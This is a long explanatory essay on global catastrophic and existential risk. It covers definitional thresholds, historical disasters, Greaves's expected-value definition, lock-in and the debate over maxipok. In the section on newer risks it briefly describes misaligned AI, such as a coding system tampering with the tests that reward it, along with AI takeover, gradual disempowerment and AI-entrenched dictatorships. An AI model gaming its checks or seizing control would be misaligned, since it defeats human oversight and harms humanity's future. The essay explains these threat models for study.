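# Global catastrophic risk as a category, and the place of misaligned AI and lock-in within it

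## What a global catastrophic risk is, and how much harm it takes

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people or civilization on a world scale. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. Many writers now add two quite different dangers: artificial intelligence that pursues aims nobody intended, and political power that nobody can remove any more. Writers broadly agree on the idea but disagree about how much harm a risk must threaten to qualify, so whether some candidates belong in the category depends on the threshold used.

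Risk, in this literature, combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Baum (2009), a review of the book that popularized the field's name, defines it as the product of the two. This definition applies expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the 1990s the US Congress and NASA set up the Spaceguard Survey to look for large asteroids and comets that might hit Earth, although the chance of such a collision was only around one in 500,000 per year (Baum 2018). Suppose a collision killed a quarter of today's 8.3 billion people, or about two billion. The expected toll would be about 4,000 deaths a year. In almost every year nobody would die, but the average is high enough to justify funding the search.

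A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or an AI system. The hazard is only part of the risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives the example of an earthquake, which would happen whether or not anyone lived nearby, but whose death toll depends largely on where and how people build. A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely but is not itself a catastrophe. Conflict between great powers is a standard example because it raises the odds of nuclear war.

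An existential catastrophe, the worst kind of global catastrophe, ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been worth. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Some laws use "existential risk" for human extinction alone. A pandemic that killed half a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

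### How the idea formed

People have imagined the end of the world for as long as they have had religions, but they began calculating its probability more recently. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, suggest that the first scientific study of such a risk came from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Before the first test, some of its physicists suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They studied the problem and found that known physics made ignition very unlikely.

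Nuclear weapons then became the first serious candidate for a man-made global catastrophe. In the 1950s the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued in print over whether losing the Cold War would be better than a nuclear war that ended humanity. In the 1980s research on nuclear winter predicted that smoke from burning cities would rise into the atmosphere, spread around the world, block sunlight and ruin harvests, so countries with no part in the war would starve too. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1983 that this made nuclear war a threat to all future generations as well, and that preventing it was therefore far more urgent than the immediate death toll implied.

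In the 1970s, economists began to model environmental catastrophes, though they had more mathematics than evidence about the far future. Work from several fields came together around the turn of the century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. A 2008 volume by 25 authors, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, made "global catastrophic risk" the standard phrase. Baum and Barrett trace the older term "global catastrophe" to a 1999 book by Atkinson, and list it with alternatives such as "doomsday", "oblivion" and "ultimate harm".

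The field has since grown. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a large bibliographic database for works that use either term and found around 10 from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Some of these works mention the terms only in passing. AI is the largest topic by number of papers, with climate change a close second.

Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that their table of contents looks like a jumble, and ask whether the topic makes more sense than a book on gardening, matrix algebra and Byzantine history would. They defend the grouping partly on the grounds that some of the risks cause harm in the same way. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes afterwards, through the breakdown of social order. They also point out that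 the same methods and errors of judgement turn up across the whole range. Their practical argument is that attention and money are scarce, and anyone who studies one danger at a time may spend everything on whichever is in the news, or reduce one risk in a way that increases another. This last argument requires only that the risks compete for the same resources, so it is the easiest to extend to newer risks such as AI.

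### The newer candidates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The term doesn't specify what aims the system pursues or who, if anyone, commands it. An AGI could take over most of the work of a laboratory, a ministry or a military staff, so both its failures and its ownership could matter on a world scale. The 2008 volume already had a chapter on advanced AI. According to Baum's review, the chapter raised the possibility that such a system might eventually destroy humanity or, if it were friendly, protect humanity from all the other risks in the book.

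Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than by writing out the systems' aims, and the measure rarely matches exactly what the developers care about. For example, a coding system rewarded when tests pass may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Such behavior is a nuisance in a weak system, but misalignment could be catastrophic in a system capable enough to resist correction. The most extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A slower possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power.

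Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that reversal is very unlikely for a very long time. Rulers, values and institutions can all be locked in. Entrenched power is the political form of lock-in, in which a person or small group holds control that others can no longer remove. Past dictators have died, lost wars or lost the loyalty of their soldiers, and their regimes have often ended as a result. Power is entrenched in this sense when none of these events would end the regime, perhaps because machines have replaced the soldiers and officials whose obedience a ruler used to need. If lock-in leaves a lasting civilization in a terrible state that it cannot escape, the result is an unrecoverable dystopia. Jehn and colleagues list a long-lasting global dictatorship among the outcomes that researchers commonly judge to be similar in magnitude to human extinction.

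### Where writers draw the line

Most later work starts from Bostrom and Cirkovic's deliberately loose definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Their candidates range from volcanic eruptions to worldwide tyrannies.

The editors then sort risks on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, which can be one person, a locality, most of the world, or all future generations as well. Intensity is how badly it affects them. A harm can be imperceptible, endurable, or terminal. An endurable harm is significant but doesn't ruin a person's quality of life, while a terminal harm either kills or permanently and drastically reduces quality of life. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, and global warming of a thousandth of a degree is global and imperceptible. A global catastrophic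 risk has to be at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity.

The editors give numbers only as markers. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, while one that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not. The editors deliberately leave the thousandfold gap between these figures vague because they see no need for a precise cut-off. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, falls inside this gap.

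Later writers have often treated these markers as a fixed rule. Baum's review defines a global catastrophe as one causing roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. Baum and Barrett describe the whole range, from 10,000 to 10 million deaths, as a minimum threshold, and understate both dollar figures by a factor of ten. A disaster that killed three million people might or might not be a global catastrophe under the original text, but it would not be one under a strict cutoff of 10 million deaths.

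Other definitions set much higher thresholds, as shares of the population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, counts events that might kill a tenth of humanity or, in the wording that ScienceAlert quotes, have a comparable impact. Atkinson's 1999 definition, as Baum and Barrett report it, requires the death of at least a quarter of humanity. With 8.3 billion people alive, these thresholds are about 830 million and 2.1 billion deaths. The lower one is 83 times the figure that Bostrom and Cirkovic accept as a clear case.

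Baum and Barrett think all such numbers are arbitrary, since nothing in particular happens at the ten-millionth death or at the 10% mark. They prefer a criterion that Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014, under which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and return to something like normal, and pushes it into a significantly worse state. A rubber band similarly returns to its shape after many pulls of different strengths, until one snaps it. An event qualifies if it pushes the system past that breaking point, whatever the size of the initial shock.

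Defining a global catastrophe by whether civilization could recover gives a reason for setting the threshold at a particular point, but that point is hard to find. Nobody knows how many deaths or failed harvests civilization could suffer before it stopped recovering, whereas a death toll can at least be estimated afterwards.

The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks still lack a single crisp definition. A 2022 United States statute sets no death count. Recent AI laws use "catastrophic" for tolls far below all the thresholds above.

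### Four disasters, four thresholds

The table applies each definition to four past disasters to show how much the definitions differ. The death tolls are ranges of common estimates, and the populations are approximate. The last column is a judgement, because the resilience criterion has no unit of measurement.

| Disaster | Deaths | World population then | Share killed | 10 million deaths | 10% of humanity | 25% of humanity | Beyond civilization's resilience |
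|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 75–200 million | 440 million | 17–45% | Yes | Yes | Depends on the estimate | No |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1.8 billion | 1–6% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | 2.3 billion | 3–4% | Yes | No | No | Arguable |
| COVID-19 | 15–30 million | 7.8 billion | 0.2–0.4% | Yes, on excess deaths | No | No | No |

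All four events pass the 2008 test. If the threshold were a tenth of humanity, only the Black Death would pass, and even the deadliest war in history would fall short. If it were a quarter, the Black Death might not pass either.

The evidence for the Black Death's death toll is poor, and popular accounts make it look stronger than it is. ScienceAlert says the plague killed up to 200 million people, or about 20% of the world's population. Those figures can't both be right, because they imply a world population of a billion, which was not reached until around 1800. On the usual population estimates, 200 million deaths would have been closer to 45%. HuffPost gives a more cautious share, perhaps nearer one person in six, which matches the bottom of the table's range. Some accounts go as low as one in ten, which is the threshold Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use. The Black Death, often cited as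 the model of a global catastrophe, therefore meets the 10% threshold on most estimates but the 25% threshold only on the high ones.

Whether COVID-19 qualifies as a global catastrophe depends on how deaths are counted. Governments have reported about seven million confirmed deaths, which falls between ten thousand and ten million, where the definition is vague. But that count misses many people who died untested or because hospitals were full, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, and estimates that run into 2023 approach twice that. The economic marker also supports counting the pandemic as a global catastrophe, since the International Monetary Fund projected lost output of more than 10 trillion dollars.

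A threshold set as a fixed number of deaths or dollars also becomes a smaller share of the world's population or output as they grow. Ten million deaths was more than 2% of humanity when the Black Death began and is about 0.12% today. Ten trillion dollars was roughly a sixth of annual world output in 2008 and is now less than a tenth. A percentage threshold avoids this problem, but ten million deaths may be no less of a catastrophe because more people are alive elsewhere.

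The choice of threshold also affects whether there are past cases to study. On the 2008 figures, global catastrophes are a recurring part of history, and Bostrom and Cirkovic list about a dozen, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the two world wars. Some of those happened almost entirely inside one country, so they count as global only because of the size of their toll. On Atkinson's figure, there may be no case in recorded history, which would leave no past frequency to use in estimating the probability of one.

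Few past disasters clearly count as global catastrophes if the test is whether civilization fails to recover. Medieval Europe lost somewhere between a quarter and half of its people to the plague without anything historians would call a collapse of civilization. The Second World War is harder to classify. World population and output had passed their pre-war levels within about a decade, which suggests recovery, but the war also destroyed states, hastened the end of the European colonial empires and produced the first nuclear weapons. Bostrom remarked that the world wars and the 1918 influenza hardly show on a graph of world population since 1900. Baum and Barrett object that a disaster's harm should be measured against how the world would have been without it, and that a small permanent difference can add up to more than a large temporary one.

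### A takeover without deaths

Suppose that a small group, or an AI system, gains control of every government on Earth without killing anyone. It might do this through blackmail, or by owning the machines that ministries and armies depend on. Farms and shops keep operating, and the world economy may even grow faster than before. But no election, court, army or foreign power can ever remove the new rulers.

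Such an event meets none of the death thresholds in the table, because it kills no one. It may well fall short of the dollar threshold too. An economist could put a price on lost freedom, but whether the event met the threshold would then depend on the price chosen. The phrase "comparable impact" in the 2016 definition could cover the takeover, but the definition doesn't say how to judge whether a harm without deaths is comparable to the death of a tenth of humanity.

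Whether the takeover meets the resilience criterion depends on how the criterion is read. Civilization does not collapse, so the takeover fails if collapse is required. If the criterion instead requires a change of state that civilization cannot undo, the takeover clearly involves one, and it qualifies if the new state is significantly worse. The ordinary meaning of resilience is also awkward here, because the new regime's own extreme resilience is the problem.

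Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly meant to include cases like this. They name worldwide tyrannies among their candidates, their volume has a chapter on totalitarianism, and they class a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life as "terminal" in their grid. They also leave room at the far end of the scale for conditions worse than death, such as permanent slavery or mind control. However, their two markers are measured in deaths and dollars, and they list past totalitarian regimes because those regimes killed more than ten million people. A reader who applies these figures will leave out any tyranny that falls below both markers, even though the editors' description includes it.

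The dispute between Russell and Hook was already about more than the number of deaths. Asking whether defeat by the other side would be better or worse than extinction means comparing political subjection and death on the same scale. What would that scale have to measure?

It would need duration, to begin with. Baum and Barrett offer the idea of a "permanent catastrophe", an event that permanently lowers the total well-being of everyone alive at any given time. A rough calculation shows how much the time dimension matters. Assume that the takeover makes each person's life 5% worse than it would have been, and that the population stays at 8.3 billion. The loss is then equivalent to 415 million years of good life for every year the regime lasts. Compare that with deaths, assuming that each person killed loses 40 years:

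| Disaster | Years of life lost | Time for the takeover to do equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 400 million | about 1 year |
| 10% of humanity | 33 billion | 80 years |
| 25% of humanity | 83 billion | 200 years |

The 5% loss is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out grief, disorder and the children the dead would have had. With a loss of 1%, it would take five times as long to reach each threshold. A regime that lasts thousands of years would reach every threshold at either figure. A casualty count misses this because it doesn't include harm that continues after the deaths stop.

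Duration is harder to measure than deaths, because nobody could observe ten years after a takeover that it was permanent. The definition therefore has to rest on a forecast, most naturally of the chance of reversal. A regime with a steady 2% chance of falling in any year lasts 50 years on average and, on the figures above, does less harm than the death of a tenth of humanity. A regime with a 0.01% chance lasts 10,000 years on average, but the two might look identical on the day of the takeover.

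The 5% raises a harder problem. Rulers who wanted no trouble might keep their subjects healthy, entertained and content, so measured well-being would hardly drop and might even rise. Anyone who still thinks this is terrible must be counting something other than how people feel. It could be the loss of control, meaning people's ability to remove those who govern them and change course after a mistake. It could also be the loss of the better futures that the takeover has closed off. That last loss can be enormous even if nobody alive is worse off than the day before, because the right comparison is with what people could have gone on to build.

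Including these losses makes the category rather broad. Baum and Barrett accept that on their measure even a single death might count if its effects never faded, so a usable definition still needs a minimum size of harm. It also has to distinguish good permanent changes from bad ones, because a permanent end to slavery would be a lock-in too, and few people would call it a catastrophe. Permanence can make a harm larger but is not itself a harm, so identifying a catastrophe requires a judgement about which futures are worth having. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines definitions that make this judgement explicit by measuring how far an event lowers the expected value of the future.

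## Existential catastrophe, with and without extinction

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was far greater.

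The death toll alone would support the majority view. A war that killed 99% of people today would kill about 8.2 billion and leave 83 million. Killing the survivors as well would add only about 1% to the toll, but it would also prevent all their descendants from living. Parfit pointed out that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old.

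Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If the 83 million and their descendants never got beyond subsistence farming, the 99% war would also destroy most of what the future could have held. Parfit's reason for thinking extinction so much worse than mass death therefore also applies to some disasters that people survive.

### Definitions based on potential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes Parfit's passage and fits the idea into a revised version of the 2008 grid. The scope of a harm can now be "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all future generations, and the worst level of severity, previously "terminal", is now "crushing". Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, had classified them only as global and terminal. A 99% war followed by complete recovery would fit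 the 2002 category but not the 2013 one.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, where that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that his "humanity" includes our descendants even if they are no longer *Homo sapiens*, and that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

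Both definitions include more than extinction because humanity can lose its potential while people survive. Greaves gives three examples. A war or pandemic could permanently reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world and make most future lives miserable, or extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support. Bostrom's classes of existential risk also include a permanent halt to progress and a disastrous use of very advanced technology.

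An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, much as people now conserve giant pandas. Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe if their successors, biological or artificial, had lives worth living. In an online *Discussion Thread* (2025), Cotton-Barratt expects that some intelligence from Earth would usually survive even if every human died. He therefore concludes that work on existential risk from AI is almost entirely about improving futures in which some intelligence survives.

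Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the lives at stake in an existential catastrophe is 10¹⁶. It assumes that Earth could sustain a billion people for Parfit's billion years, with lives of about a century. On this figure, lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. His estimates that include space settlement and conscious software reach 10⁵² lives.

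These are estimates of how many people could live, but expected value also depends on how long humanity is likely to last. If every century brought a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would survive for about ten more centuries on average, and the same population of a billion would add up to only 10 billion lives. That is not much more than the toll of the 99% war, so the gap between 99% and 100% would no longer be enormous. The large figures require the risk to fall close to zero at some point. Bostrom thinks this is plausible for a very advanced civilization, because it could settle many planets and would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. Parfit's conclusion is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger.

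### From extinction to expected value

Greaves compares four ways of defining an existential catastrophe, beginning with the extinction of humanity. Taken literally, this definition would make a catastrophe unavoidable, since the universe will eventually be unable to support life. It would also count our gradual evolution into another species as a catastrophe, though that might be harmless. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The amended version still leaves out a permanent dictatorship and a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

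One could include them by counting any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. But nobody could be sure at the time that such a catastrophe had happened, since people can only forecast whether a loss will be permanent. The definition also has the odd consequence that helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if the small delay changed which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent tyranny a century afterwards.

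Requiring a catastrophe to contain its own harm, as a tsunami contains the drownings, would exclude the road crossing but also a takeover, because most of a takeover's harm comes in the centuries that follow. Greaves doesn't think the odd result is fatal, since nobody would have had a reason to prevent the crossing. Still, it suggests measuring an event by what it does to the future's prospects rather than by what eventually follows from it.

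Her version in terms of expected value is an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a whole possible history of the world, p is the set of probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports at a given time, and E[V, p] is the expected value of V under p. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The probabilities p_C and p_X are p adjusted to suppose that C and X happen, respectively. The fraction that counts as large is α. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

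The left side is the expected loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction. An event therefore qualifies if it does more than, say, 90% as much damage as extinction would, even if no one dies.

The comparison holds only if extinction would be very bad, which some philosophers deny. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes antinatalism, the view that extinction would be better than long survival even if the additional people would be happy and make nobody else worse off. Greaves mentions other reasons for doubt, such as giving strong priority to preventing suffering or counting the harm humans do to animals.

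On such views the inequality can give absurd results. Suppose humanity's future is worth −10 and extinction is worth 0. With α at 90%, the right side is −9. An event that changes nothing has a left side of 0, which is greater than −9, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people with these views need a different benchmark, but adds that they may still want the concept, because they too can regard a totalitarian takeover as a disaster.

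### A lock-in that nobody knows about

Greaves tests the definitions on invented cases. In *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to see the regime fall. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. How should the definitions apply if the public later finds out?

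Suppose that before the discovery, people think there is a 10% chance the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is worth 2, a temporary one followed by recovery is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value is then 90.2. If the evaluator treats the discovery as ordinary news, permanence becomes certain and the expected value drops to 2, a loss of 98%. On this calculation the discovery is an existential catastrophe, although it only revealed that the regime was already permanent.

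Greaves avoids this by adjusting the probabilities with counterfactual imaging instead. The evaluator asks what the event would cause, holding fixed everything that came before it. Learning that a barometer's needle has dropped makes a storm more likely, but supposing that someone pushes the needle down does not. Similarly, the public's discovery does not make the dictatorship permanent, so under imaging the expected value stays at 90.2 and the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

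The takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, but whether it does seems to depend on how it is described. For someone who knows nothing of the regime's technology, the expected value falls from 100 to only 90.2 if the event is described as "a dictatorship takes over", which is far too small a drop, but to 2 if it is described as "a dictatorship that nobody can remove takes over". Greaves considers avoiding this problem by using objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Once the regime has its technology, the chance of recovery is close to zero whether or not the public is aware of it. She still leans towards evidence-based probabilities, because it is unclear which science, from chemistry to political theory, should supply the objective chances.

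Evidence-based probabilities also have a problem with catastrophes that everybody knows about. If a permanent regime took over in 2010 and the whole world has known it ever since, probabilities assessed in 2023 already include the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them. Greaves answers by asking whether the takeover was a catastrophe at the time, starting from the evidence available before it occurred.

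### Potential and the escape hatch

Most writers on existential risk speak of lost potential rather than lost expected value. On the simplest reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. She also gives a less far-fetched example.

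In *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it before humanity dies out. Suppose humanity's prospects before the takeover are worth 100, extinction is worth 0, a lasting regime is worth 2, and an overthrow restores the value to 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. The takeover has destroyed about 97% of the expected value, but the best possible future is as good as before.

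If potential means the best possible future, this takeover is no existential catastrophe at all. That is hard to accept, because nobody would shrug off the loss of 97% of humanity's prospects on the grounds that a small hope remained. Under the expected-value test, by contrast, the size of the hope matters:

| Chance that people ever overthrow the regime | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Existential catastrophe if α is 90%? | If α is 50%? |
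|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2.98 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 6.9 | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 11.8 | 88% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 51 | 49% | No | No |

The takeover stops counting once the chance of overthrow passes about 8% under the stricter threshold, or about 49% under the looser one. Nobody could estimate a future rebellion's chances accurately enough to tell 7% from 9%, so the choice of α will matter in many real cases.

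Even if the unlikely overthrow did happen, the earlier takeover would still have been an existential catastrophe, given the evidence available at the time. Greaves calls the overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. In the example, the overthrow would raise the expected value from about 3 to 100.

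Ord has also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it possibly can. Greaves rejects this definition too. People worry about permanent dictatorships because humanity may not act well, and a definition that assumes ideal conduct would exclude such dictatorships. She concludes that "potential", sensibly understood, is just another word for expected value.

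### Overlap with global catastrophes and astronomical suffering

Greaves's last case concerns permanence. In *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people during the 21st century and tortures them all their lives. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 the world is back to normal. If the rest of the future is worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, the total is zero, which is as bad as extinction. The case therefore passes the expected-value test, even though the future after 2200 is unharmed.

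Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes brief suffering on this scale. She prefers the narrower definition for a practical reason, which is that it directs attention to the realistic dangers, all of which would make the whole future worse. The requirement does not imply that brief suffering on this scale would matter less, but someone who cares mainly about suffering may need another concept for it.

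Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has occurred on Earth. Many would also be existential risks. A permanent future worth −100 would lose twice as much as extinction does in the examples above. But an s-risk need not be existential. The sadist's victims are one example, and another is a vast, mostly happy civilization that also contains enormous numbers of suffering animals or conscious machines. Whether that civilization had fulfilled its potential would depend on how much happiness could outweigh the suffering. This future might not be a global catastrophe either, if that term covers only harm to humans. Bostrom notes that his severity scale could include a level beyond crushing, which he calls "hellish", but he doesn't explore it.

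Whether every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk depends on which harms the latter category covers. If it covers all serious damage to well-being on a world scale, including the loss of well-being that future people would have had, existential catastrophes are its worst cases. If it covers only deaths and economic losses, the two categories overlap, but some existential catastrophes fall outside it. Examples are a bloodless but permanent takeover and a world in which people freely have so few children that humanity dies out over several centuries without anyone dying early. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* maps such overlaps with example scenarios.

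Many global catastrophes are clearly not existential, including some that last a very long time. The regime considered earlier, which lasts 10,000 years on average, causes a greater loss than the death of a quarter of humanity. But 10,000 years is only 0.001% of a billion years, so even if those years were worth nothing, the loss would be far below either value of α, provided that humanity recovered afterwards. A lock-in has to last for a large share of the future to count as existential, so even a regime that few political scientists would call temporary can fall short.

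### Whether "potential" assumes an ideal of growth

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object that "potential" depends on a contestable ideal. They call the dominant approach in the field "techno-utopian", which they say assumes that a future with the most advanced technology possible could hold enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have a duty to bring it about, even by exceptional means. They note that not everyone in the field holds all of these assumptions. Someone who doesn't share the ideal has little reason to accept a list of catastrophes based on it.

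Bostrom's text gives this objection some support. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. If a billion people lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years with roughly today's technology, there would be 10¹⁶ good lives, the same number Bostrom uses to show how terrible extinction would be. Yet under his classification that future is an existential catastrophe, because 10¹⁶ is so small next to 10⁵². He also suggests that permanently ruling out any radical change to human biology might be an existential catastrophe too.

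Eight years before Cremer and Kemp wrote, Bostrom argued that his case for preventing existential catastrophe does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions, better societies and people's hopes for their grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end or curtail that project. Bostrom adds that it would frustrate many people's strongest preferences and betray a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Many religious believers would also object to humans destroying what God had made. He expects that most people would favour prevention if they thought about it carefully.

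These arguments are persuasive about extinction or a ruinous collapse, but less so about the contented billion, who could go on painting, doing science and raising grandchildren for as long as Earth remained habitable. Adams's project and the inheritance would both survive in such a world.

Bostrom's better reply to this case is that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open and improve our ability to choose among them. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that only looked good. On this argument, the contented billion would face a catastrophe only if they could never change course. A society that chose modest technology but could reconsider would have kept its potential. This answers much of the objection, although Bostrom's list of what humanity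 needs to choose well still includes far greater technological power.

Some critics think Bostrom leaves out cases that his own definition should include. His 2002 paper classes genocide as a local risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that perpetrators of genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which fits Bostrom's idea of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. In Greaves's terms, the disagreement is about V. If value is the sum of individual well-being, the destruction of one people, however monstrous, removes a small part of the total over a billion years. If the variety of human cultures has great value in itself, the loss is larger and irreparable. The inequality does not specify V, so the critics could apply it with their own values and might then disagree with Bostrom about which events count as existential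 catastrophes.

### Whether futures are either fine or ruined

Because the stakes are so large, Bostrom proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this "maxipok" and offered it as a rule of thumb, accepting that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can completely rule out extinction, so the worst case is always that everyone dies soon, and people who planned only for that would have little reason to do anything but enjoy themselves.

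The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that this rule leaves out much of what matters. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) proposes working to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing catastrophes. In the post announcing the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says that a surviving humanity will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), one of the essays argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target.

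MacAskill and Assadi then argue against maxipok with an example. In it, advanced biological weapons have created a 1% chance that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the world 5% less valuable at every later time. Anyone who followed maxipok would choose the government.

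To see why this is a mistake, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline without it. Suppose a good future is worth 100, and the world government cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lowers the value of the future to 95. Preventing extinction adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and making the future worse subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5, so the expected value falls from 99 to 95. The government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

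The 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds, yet here it outweighs a risk of extinction. A certain, permanent loss of 40% would not qualify either, though it would be forty times as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. So a ruler who entrenched himself and governed tolerably might do enormous harm without causing an existential catastrophe under either threshold.

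Maxipok would still be a good guide if such middling futures were very unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy", the claim that almost all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, and that no action can move them to somewhere in between. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

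Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilization might gradually find its way to the best possible path. If so, a civilization that reached 1% of the possible value would probably go on to reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps to avoid ever hearing moral arguments.

Alternatively, a very good future might be fairly easy to reach. A hundred billion happy people at a time, living in peace and freedom, might already have most of the value that any future could have. If goodness is limited in this way, most decent futures are close to the limit. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad suffering can get, since twice as many people in torment seems about twice as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future could be immensely worse than the best one is good. Even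 a minute chance of it would then make humanity's survival bad on average. This view would give someone a reason to welcome extinction, which is the opposite of maxipok.

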